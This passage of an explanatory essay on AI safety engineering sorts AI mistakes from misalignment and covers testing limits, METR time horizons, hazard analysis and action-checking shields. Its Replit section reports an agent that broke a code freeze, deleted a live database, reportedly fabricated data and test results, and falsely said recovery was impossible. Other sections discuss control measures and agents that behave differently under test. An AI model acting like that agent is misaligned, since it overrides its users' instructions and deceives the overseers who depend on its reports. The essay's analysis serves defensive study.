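On the narrow reading, repeating the advice was misalignment if anything inside the model marked the post as a joke, and otherwise it was a mistake. The two would look the same to a user. Google's remedy, which included limits on satire, would have helped in either case.

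The argument that a missing ability is the absence of a reason, and so can't be an intrinsic reason, would defend the example but would also excuse a good deal of misalignment. A bank could say its biased loan system lacks the ability to judge applicants without using their protected status. Shah and colleagues may have this argument in mind, since they attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information.

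### Biased loan decisions

Suppose a bank's model rejects 30 per cent of applicants from a minority group and 20 per cent of other applicants who are just as likely to repay. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model infers group membership from names and postcodes and lowers the score. The reason is intrinsic, so this is misalignment.
- The model learned from the decisions of loan officers who discriminated. This is also misalignment, because the training data were faulty, even though the model copied them accurately.
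- A credit agency's records leave out more of the minority applicants' past repayments, and nobody told the model. The reason is extrinsic, so this is a mistake.

The bank can't distinguish between these explanations from the rejection rates alone. It could change only the name and postcode on a set of applications and see whether the scores change. It could also compare the agency's records with applicants' bank statements. The cause matters because retraining would address a bias in the model but would not correct the agency's records.

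None of these explanations involves a model trying to evade an audit. A biased loan model is misaligned by definition, yet ordinary testing should work about as well on its bias as on a mistake. Standard safety engineering therefore covers some misalignment as well as the mistakes that the plan sets aside.

### False answers and signs of doubt

When an assistant invents a court case, researchers can look for signs of the invention in its internal activity. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe trained on this activity to predict, as each word appears, whether it belongs to an invented item. To get training data, the researchers had language models write long answers to factual prompts, then used a separate model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in them.

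The probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen invented item above a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, a simple probe scored 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusted the model scored 0.90. A method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ scored 0.71. The labels were imperfect. In a check with planted errors, the labelling system caught 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the unaltered items.

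Many of these inventions would count as misalignment under the probe test. But Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect inventions in text that other models had written. The signal may therefore partly reflect how implausible the text would seem to any well-read reader, rather than the writing model's own doubt.

Some false answers leave much weaker signs than others. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave two open models 12,293 factual queries each. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant the model was relying on something it associated with that name.

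A model can give a wrong birthplace for different reasons. If it has no information about a woman called Brenda Johnston, it may give her birthplace as Portland. It may give Barack Obama's as Chicago because "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in its training data. On one of the models tested, detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on errors of the first kind, but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on errors of the second.

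On the narrow reading, the Johnston error is misalignment, because the model contains a sign that something is wrong, and the Obama error is closer to a mistake. On the broad reading, by contrast, the Obama error is misalignment, because a learned association caused it, and the Johnston error looks more like a mistake, because the model lacked the information.

A probe may also be detecting how hard the question is rather than any doubt in the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that had no access to the model's internal activity. On a 784-question test of one small model, the probe was at most about 3 percentage points better at predicting correct answers. On another small model, it was 21 to 25 points better on two standard sets of trivia questions. The same false answer could thus be a mistake from one model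 and misalignment from another.

Even when a model contains the right answer but gives the wrong one, the fault may be very simple. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time, though half the conclusions were invalid. An internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" also separated them well, with an AUC of 0.89, but "yes" always had the higher probability. Changing one number, the cut-off between the two answers, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

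This model would count as misaligned, since it contained the right verdict but gave the wrong one. Yet nothing about it resembles deception, and a small calibration repaired it. When the task was instead to follow long paths across a grid, Villuri and colleagues found almost no sign of the right verdict inside the model. Its wrong answers there came from inability, so they are better classed as mistakes.

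Training can also weaken the signs of doubt. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that probes were less accurate on models with extra training in reasoning than on versions without it. On the narrow reading, if training erased a model's doubts, some wrong answers that had counted as misalignment would count as mistakes instead, even if none of its answers became more accurate.

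### The Replit database

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change a live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, erasing records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts.

A file of directions for the agent included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Hackaday (2025), but the agent ran a database push command that wiped the data. It first told Lemkin only that the database appeared empty. When he questioned it, it said it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries returned nothing. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly also produced fake data and fabricated test results.

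The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data by rolling back (returning the system to an earlier saved state). He tried it anyway, and it worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin credits the rollback in a post quoted by LatestLY. Hackaday's early report that everything was lost was wrong. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback reverses database changes.

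SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Until then, Replit apps had used one database for both development and live customer data. The company began automatically creating separate databases for each, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

The public record supports several explanations of the deletion. The agent may not have known that its command would reach live data, which would make the deletion a mistake. It may have lost track of the freeze during a long session, a failure of ability like the one behind the pizza advice. Or training may have taught it to put finishing a task ahead of following an instruction, which would be misalignment. Breaking the freeze is harder to excuse than losing the data, because the agent had the rule in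 writing. The false statement about the rollback could likewise have come from ignorance or from a learned habit of answering confidently without checking.

The agent's confession does little to show whether it made a mistake or was misaligned. Sean Goedecke noted in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin pressed the agent hard and even asked it for a grovelling apology letter. A language model under that kind of pressure may say it panicked because people usually apologize that way. Nobody has published an examination of what was happening inside the model.

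### Objections to sorting by fault

Some critics, including Mowshowitz, object to asking who was at fault. He argues that fault is a poor guide to which actions lead to good outcomes, and he points out that the plan's four risk areas leave out errors by the person giving instructions. For example, an operator might tell the grid agent to shut down a line, wrongly believing that no hospital depends on it. The agent would be doing what the operator meant, but the remedy is the same as for many AI mistakes, which is to check what the line supplies before anyone can switch it off. Mowshowitz still thinks that solving the four areas would probably give people time to fix whatever falls between them. He worries more that people will define the areas too narrowly.

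The AI researcher David Krueger raised an earlier objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argued that "accident" excuses negligent developers by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the event, and that "misuse" suggests malicious intent, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects most existential risk from AI to come from people who accept some danger to everyone in return for a large personal benefit, under incentives that reward doing so. He compares the situation to climate change.

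Rohin Shah replied that people do assign blame for accidents with products, as they blamed Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. He thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that no particular person or company had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people would just ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

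That worry applies to the 2025 plan too. A harm can count as a mistake even when the developer was grossly negligent, because the definition depends only on what the developer intended. At Replit, the agent could change live data, and a written instruction was supposed to stop it. Even if the agent made an honest mistake, the set-up was a failure of ordinary engineering.

Shah and colleagues answer that the groups exist to help people choose mitigations. Zeshen, a commenter on Krueger's post, made a similar point about guns. Safety protocols can prevent deaths from mistaking a real gun for a prop, but school shootings call for laws and security, and wars call for diplomacy. Krueger accepted that the distinction might help in very limited contexts, but thought AI was too unlike guns for the comparison to work.

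This is a good answer to the complaint about blame. It also means that the groups should be judged by how well they identify remedies, which they do with mixed success. The plan describes the AI system as an adversary in misalignment cases. That description fits a system that hides its aims from its overseers, but not a biased loan model or a small model that always answers yes. When choosing safeguards, it is more useful to ask whether the system would try to get around them than whether it "knew" about the harm.

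### When the cause is unknown

After an incident like the one at Replit, even before anyone knows the cause, an engineer should remove the agent's ability to change live systems, restore the data, and save the logs, the instructions and the exact version of the model. The agent's own explanation can suggest what to investigate, but the engineer should check it against the logs, as Lemkin did in effect when he tried the rollback.

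The engineer can then rebuild the situation with fake data and run it many times, changing one thing at a time. Repetition matters because the same agent may act differently from run to run.

| Change to the set-up | Informative result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the database is live | The deletions stop | It lacked information |
| Repeat the freeze instruction before each action | The deletions stop | It had lost track of the instruction |
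| Give the agent an approved way to leave the task unfinished | The deletions stop | It had learned to put finishing ahead of the rule |
| Suggest to the agent that nobody will read the logs | The deletions become more frequent | It takes oversight into account, as an adversary would |

These results are evidence, not proof. An agent that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use, and more than one explanation may be true.

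If the cause is still unclear, it is safest to prepare for both a mistake and misalignment. Shah and colleagues advise combining defences when harms overlap, which also makes sense when nobody can tell which area a harm belongs to. Against misalignment, they would treat the AI system like an employee who might be disloyal, limiting its access and monitoring it closely. An honest agent can still do damage by mistake with the access it has, so the engineer also needs backups that the agent can't alter and a check on destructive commands.

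Defences against mistakes sometimes conflict with defences against misalignment. More information helps an honest agent avoid mistakes, but a disloyal agent could use it to cause harm. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read widely but change very little. The grid agent, for example, should be able to see the maintenance schedule but not edit it. The agent should not see details of how the operator monitors it, however, because an honest agent rarely needs them to do its job.

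## Testing: what trials can show about a failure rate

Engineers test a system before release to estimate how often it will fail once people use it. Testing suits unintended errors because nothing steers them towards the cases the testers left out. If the testers draw their cases from the same mix as real use, the failure rate in the test is a fair estimate of the rate in use.

Suppose the company that runs the grid agent replays 2,000 switching requests, picked at random from last year's logs, and the agent mishandles 20. The best estimate is that it will mishandle 1 per cent of next year's requests, with a statistical margin of about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. The company can make this estimate without understanding the agent's weights, as long as next year's requests resemble last year's.

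### How much a clean record proves

If the agent handles every request correctly, its failure rate may still be above zero. Let p be the probability of failure on each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To see how large p could plausibly be, find the value at which such a clean record would come up only one time in twenty:

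(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of n trials without a failure would be less than 5 per cent. Testers can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed at one trial a minute |
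|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

In aviation, the usual target rate for catastrophic failures of a critical system is less than one in a billion per flight hour. To show this by testing alone, an aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years, and any significant change to the software would restart the count.

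AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, so 3 million trials of a chatbot are feasible, but checking the results may take more work than producing them. If a person needs half an hour to check each piece of an agent's work, 3,000 trials take 1,500 hours to check. Even after 3 million trials without a failure, a company whose agents take 10 million actions a day could still have ten failures a day.

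### Why an adversary breaks the inference

The calculation assumes that p is the same in the test and in use. An adversary can make it differ in two ways, one of which is to choose requests that make the system fail. Suppose a payment system fails on one request in 10 million. A test of 3,000 random requests will almost certainly miss that request. This does little harm to the estimate for ordinary customers, who will rarely send it either. But a thief who discovers it will send it every time, so the failure rate for the thief will be 100 per cent.

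The adversary may also be the AI system under test. If an agent steals money only when it finds signs that the bank is real, it can pass a million trials with a fake bank and still steal from a real one. Testers can search for the worst case instead of sampling, but this gives them a list of weaknesses, which they can't convert into a failure rate.

Shah and colleagues therefore have good reason to treat the absence of an adversary as a great advantage, but that advantage doesn't make very rare failures measurable.

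### The limit for very rare failures

Software engineers studied this problem long before anyone raised it for AI agents. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Ordinary testing would take far too long, so they examined two possible shortcuts.

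One shortcut for estimating a failure rate is a reliability growth model. As programmers fix each fault that appears, the gaps between failures get longer, and an engineer extrapolates the trend. Butler and Finelli found that these models still required excessive amounts of testing.

The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each fail once in about 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because two teams may misread the same ambiguous requirement, for example. Confirming that joint failures are that rare would require observing both versions for billions of hours, and the second version was supposed to make such a test unnecessary.

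Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar view. They noted that requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating the required reliability is usually harder than achieving it. A clean test record can support only limited confidence. Someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, should conclude after 1,000 clean trials that there is only about a one in two chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean.

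In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later wrote that engineers can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the most demanding safety role, but with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

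Critical software can be safe even when pre-release testing alone can't show it. Aircraft, for example, have a very good safety record that such testing could not have established by itself. A developer can show with a few weeks of trials that an AI mistake is "extremely unlikely" if that means one in a thousand, but needs other evidence if it means one in a billion.

### What engineers add to testing

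A stress test gets more from each trial by concentrating on difficult conditions. Suppose storms account for 1 per cent of the grid agent's requests. A random sample would need 300,000 requests to include 3,000 from storms. If testers instead run 3,000 storm cases and see no failure, they can put the failure rate in storms below one in 1,000, so storm failures should affect fewer than one in 100,000 requests overall. Testers can only save trials this way if they know in advance that storms are the problem.

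In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault, such as freezing a temperature reading or disconnecting the maintenance database, and watch whether the agent stops, asks for help or carries on as if nothing had happened. This shows how the system behaves after a fault, but not how often the fault will occur.

A formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those nobody would think to test. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that life-critical systems demand formal methods, but that the mathematics is manageable only if designers build the system to suit it. It is much more realistic to prove that a small program never lets the current exceed a fixed limit than to prove that a large language model will never damage a power line, which is far beyond formal methods.

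All of these methods depend on someone first identifying the danger. Engineers do that through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm.

### A hazard analysis of the grid agent

Nancy Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, not only from broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts it for AI systems that learn by trial and error, and lists five steps. They might apply to the grid agent as follows.

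To define the purpose, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a hospital losing power or a repair worker being electrocuted, and then describe the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is a line carrying more current than its present condition allows, and reversing it gives the constraint that no line may do so. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for frontier AI in the same way, including one that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities.

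The analysts draw the control structure as boxes and arrows. The agent sends commands to switches, and sensors return the load on each line. An operator sets the agent's goals and can override it. Repair crews report damage to a scheduling office, but the diagram has no arrow from that office to the agent.

The analysts identify unsafe control actions by asking how each command could create a hazard if given, withheld, mistimed, or continued for too long or too short a time.

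| What happens to the command | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The agent gives it | It sends more power down a line that is awaiting repair |
| The agent doesn't give it | It fails to reduce the load on an overheating line |
| The timing or order is wrong | It switches off one line before its replacement is carrying power |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps up an emergency load after the emergency has ended |

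The analysts then identify loss scenarios, which describe why each unsafe action might occur. The agent could overload the damaged line because it never receives the repair schedule, because the schedule is a week old, or because two lines have almost the same name.

The company could derive safety requirements such as connecting the schedule to the agent, lowering the permitted load on any line with an outdated inspection record, and giving every line an unmistakable label.

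Everything in the main scenario works, including the agent and the switches, and the office keeps accurate records. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard if the controls around it are inadequate. Thousands of trials in a simulator where every line is in good repair would not reveal the problem.

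STPA doesn't produce a failure rate, and its results depend on what the analysts think to include. It is best at finding missing information and missing controls, so it suits mistakes with extrinsic reasons. It also gives testers cases to add to their sample.

The method isn't yet routine at AI companies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that companies publish the hazard-analysis method they use and, if they have none, start a trial with one or two people working on a single threat. Someone with a background in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks. The case for giving mistakes low priority depends partly on this standard practice, so it is worth that small effort.

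### Success every time

A system with a high average success rate can still be unreliable over repeated use. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task. If an agent does a daily job correctly with probability 0.9, independently each day, pass^8 is 0.9^8, so it has about a 43% chance of getting through eight days without an error.

An average success rate over many tasks doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or always on the same few. Suppose one agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tenths of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 90 per cent, but the average chance of succeeding on all eight of eight runs of a task is 43 per cent for the first agent and 90 per cent for the second. Consistent failures are also easier to deal with. One trial is enough to reveal that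 the second agent can't do a task, so its owner can assign the task to somebody else. It takes about 29 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the first agent fail.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tests agents six times on each of a set of tasks that human experts have also attempted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data which found that repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs were independent.

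### A half-life for AI agents

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. METR summarises this with a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent has a given chance of success. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for how these chances fall. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

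S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h, the half-life, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A task twice as long has the square of the success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's.

An agent with a half-life of h has a chance S of completing a task of length t = h × log₂(1/S). If the half-life is 10 hours, an 80 per cent chance of success requires tasks of at most 3.2 hours. A 99 per cent chance requires tasks of about 9 minutes, and each further nine of reliability (99.9 per cent, then 99.99) divides the length by roughly ten. Ord suggested that success falls with task length in this way because a long task consists of many small ones, and failing any of them ruins the whole. If that is right, agents are poor at recovering from their own errors.

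### Checking the model against METR's data

Ord's formula fitted the early evidence fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula gives an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. The fit was worse for GPT-5. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, but the formula gives 44 minutes at 80 per cent. METR reads both horizons from one fitted curve, so neither comparison uses a separate measurement at 80 per cent.

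Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is Ord's formula when k is 1. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. (This k is not the number of runs in pass^k.) Hamilton found k below 1 for humans and for every model he tested. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He put k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

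The change makes a large difference to short tasks. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 10 hours, the two formulas give:

| Required chance of success | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

Ord warned against trusting even the newer figures at high reliability. METR's log-logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull, but in his example it gave a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long, and the existing data can't show which is right.

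A falling hazard would suggest that agents settle into a task, but a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, a less encouraging explanation that Ord raised in 2025. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 1 hour and the other half a half-life of 100 hours, the average success rate would be 75 per cent over 1 hour and 52 per cent over 4 hours. With a single constant hazard, it would drop from 75 to 31 per cent. The mixed rate drops less because nearly all the successes at 4 hours are on the easy tasks, so the hazard appears to fall although it is constant within every task.

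Zhao shows mathematically that curves like METR's can't rule out this or even a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs give more information. With a constant hazard, four successes in a row are as hard to achieve as one success on a task four times as long, so the 50 per cent horizon for four successes should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Another analysis of METR's data, which Zhao cites, found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. That suggests a rising hazard, if the early part of a long task is no harder than a short task would be.

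To test that condition, Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic steps. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, on longer chains. Multiplying an agent's success rates on short pieces of work will therefore tend to overestimate its success rate on the whole job. Qwen3-8B's error rates returned to short-task levels when it began the second half as a new task from a correct intermediate value, so it may help to divide long jobs at points where somebody can check the result.

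Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the hazard were constant and the half-life were one hour, the success rate would fall from 98 to 71 per cent over that range.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results METR published in November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.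 If the 50 per cent horizon is 40 hours, the 99 per cent horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant hazard and about 2 minutes with k at 0.6.

METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating 99 per cent success at a single task length takes about 300 trials without a failure, each on a different task. METR's earlier suite had only about 230 tasks (METR, 2026), ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. The estimates of how long humans take on the tasks are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time would barely change.

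A more basic limitation is that these figures don't measure harm. METR counts a run as a failure whenever the agent doesn't complete the task, and most such failures, like code that doesn't run, hurt nobody. An agent with a long half-life that occasionally deletes a database could therefore do more harm than one with a short half-life whose failures are almost always harmless.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

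A small test may produce no failures even when a deployment with a million times as many requests would produce several. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate such risks in advance. Researchers estimate the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether it does. For some outputs, they can calculate this probability from those the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the output to appear. They then measure how the largest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and extend the trend.

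In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent halved while the number of queries grew a hundredfold. If it halves again with another hundredfold increase, the most dangerous of a million queries will have a 1 in 10^2 chance, so a failure that nobody saw in the test becomes quite likely in use.

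The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the tests had used, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry. They improve on the 3/n bound, which uses no information about how close each trial came to failure. A test of 10,000 queries could therefore support a forecast for 10 million, though a popular assistant may receive more than that in a day.

The method works less well for mistakes than for misuse because researchers have to specify the bad output beforehand. They can recognise instructions for making a poison, but a command to increase the load on a power line looks the same whether the line is sound or damaged. If the test queries leave out the line's condition, the probabilities do not reflect the danger.

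### What defeats testing without an adversary

Conditions change after a test. New users arrive, other software gets updated, and people give a system harder work because it handled the easy work well. Even a sample of real traffic can miss later problems, as Google found when its AI summaries met queries that its testers had not anticipated. Tests built from tidy tasks are even less like real use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, met the research group's standard for employees on its own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of how long a task can be for AI to complete it 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times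 as long as Google's. Much of that gap may reflect messier tasks and stricter standards rather than dangerous errors, but it is still a reason not to assume that a failure rate measured in one setting will hold in another.

A test also needs a definition of failure, and nobody can write a complete one for a system that does many kinds of work. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code can pass every automatic check and still be impossible to maintain. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For example, a company can test the claim that an agent never exceeds the rated current of a line, but not the claim that the agent is safe.

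Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested, which can bias the estimated failure rate even if the model isn't hostile. If training rewarded careful checking on problems that look like exams, the model could check its work in a test but skip that step in an untidy office conversation. More trials of the same kind won't correct this bias, because they all share it. Testers can reduce it by replaying real work, including the typing errors and irrelevant files, and by comparing the model's behaviour in those trials with logs from actual use.

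## Checking actions before they take effect

Testing can't find every error, so engineers also check what a system does while it runs. A shield checks each action an AI system proposes against a rule or a safe range. If the action fails the check, the shield blocks it or substitutes a safe one.

Suppose the grid agent commands 900 amperes on a line rated for 800. The shield can reject the command and return the reason to the agent, or it can replace the command with one for 800 amperes. The check doesn't depend on why the agent chose 900, so it can stop errors that never appeared in testing, as long as they lead to an action the rule forbids.

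### Cooling a data centre

The shielded system that Shah and colleagues mention cools Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discards any action for which its confidence is low. It then picks the most efficient remaining action that satisfies safety constraints written by the data centre's operators.

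The AI system runs in the cloud and sends its chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before applying them. If the AI system violates a constraint anyway, control passes smoothly to a neutral state, and the plant's conventional operating rules are available as a backup. The operators can also switch the AI system off at any time.

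For safety, Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, which reduced its efficiency somewhat. Even so, energy savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not report how many actions were blocked or compare the system with an unshielded one, so the case shows that a shield can be practical, but not how much risk it removes.

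Cooling is a favourable case. Most of what can go wrong shows up in a few measurable quantities, such as temperature. Engineers already knew the safe ranges, and a conventional controller was ready to take over.

### What a guarantee requires

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield that provably prevents certain failures. The method requires a precise statement of what must never happen and a model of the surroundings. The model can be coarse, but it has to allow for everything the surroundings might do.

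Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second and, when the inlet valve is open, flows in at between 1 and 2 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. A learning system operates the valve and tries to save energy.

Closing the valve at 99 litres would sometimes be too late. If the valve opens at 94 litres while nobody is drawing water, three seconds at 2 litres a second will bring the tank to 100. The shield therefore stops the valve from opening above 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because if the valve closed at 3, the tank could run dry before it could reopen.

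To find these limits, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. An algorithm finds every state from which the shield can still avoid failure forever, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

The shield can give the learning system a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the system's choice when that choice is unsafe. In both cases the proof is about the shield, so it holds even if nobody can read the learning system's weights. This partly answers the objection that safety engineering depends on programs that people can inspect.

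The guarantee fails if the environment does something the model excludes. If a faulty pump delivered 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow even though the shield worked as designed. Similarly, a shield that enforces the rated current would let the grid agent overload the line awaiting repair, because the rating assumes a sound line. If an agent makes a mistake because it lacks a fact, the proof covers that mistake only if the people who built the model knew the fact.

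Building such a model is much harder for an agent that works in open-ended software, because the agent can write an unlimited number of commands and their effects depend on the computer where they run. There is also no fixed list of forbidden results, since deleting a folder may be the goal of one task and a serious error in another. Recent research on formal shields still uses small artificial worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates shields on grids where an agent must avoid lava or a pursuer and software can generate the full model automatically.

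### Rules and classifiers for software agents

Developers of software agents mostly use checks without a proof. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment (the trigger) and the amount is above a set limit (the condition), the software asks the user to confirm (the response). A rule against database changes during a freeze could have stopped the Replit deletion. Such rules are predictable, but someone has to think of each danger in advance.

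A classifier can assess commands that no rule covers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced such a check for the company's coding agent. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because the user can review the edits later. Riskier actions, including most operating system commands, go to the classifier, which is a language model. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged and can approve them.

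The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

Anthropic says the classifier's targets include honest mistakes, such as when an agent wrongly believes a shared resource is only for testing. The company also tuned it to stop "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve of. Anthropic tested the classifier for false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and for misses on 52 real overeager actions.

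| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

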